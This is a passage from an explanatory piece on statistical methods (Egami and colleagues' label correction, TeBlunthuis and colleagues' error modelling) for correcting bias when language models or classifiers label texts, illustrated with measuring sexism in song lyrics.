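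The researcher then uses the adjusted labels in an ordinary regression. The method can compare men's and women's songs even if the classifier misreads one group more often, but it requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of being labelled.

Egami and colleagues tested the method with 100 human labels and a language model's labels for about 500 texts per task. On a misinformation task, the language model was 78% accurate, but the share estimated from its labels was off by 9 percentage points on average. The 95% confidence interval based on those labels contained the true share less than 1% of the time, compared with 96% for the corrected method. On a toxicity task, where the model was only 57% accurate, the correction removed a 35-point bias, but its typical error was 4.9 points, barely better than the 5.0 from using the 100 human labels alone.

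TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead model the classifier's mistakes directly. For the lyrics, one equation would describe how the chance that a song is sexist depends on year, genre and artist gender. Another would describe how the chance that the classifier flags a song depends on the song's true label and those same factors. The program fits both equations together, and for an unlabelled song it weighs both possible labels by how likely they are. This method can make good use of a small sample, but the researcher has to include the right factors in the error equation. If song length causes wrong flags and the equation leaves it out, the trend over time could still be false.

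Researchers can use the same labelled sample to check whether the classifier's error rates differ between groups. They compare an equation that predicts the classifier's flags from the true label alone with one that also uses year, genre and artist gender. If the second equation predicts the flags clearly better, it isn't safe to apply the same error rates to every group.

Researchers rarely correct their results for classification errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one made a correction. They recommend labelling a sample by hand before building a classifier, since the sample may already answer the question. If it doesn't, the labels can still be used to correct for the classifier's errors.

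All these methods treat the human labels as correct, which matters a lot when sexism is rare. If 4% of songs are sexist and labellers catch all of them but also wrongly label 3% of the others as sexist, the estimate from a random sample will be about 7%, however large the sample is. Having several people judge each song, and experts check the ones labelled sexist, would remove many of these mistakes with little extra work, because few songs would need checking.
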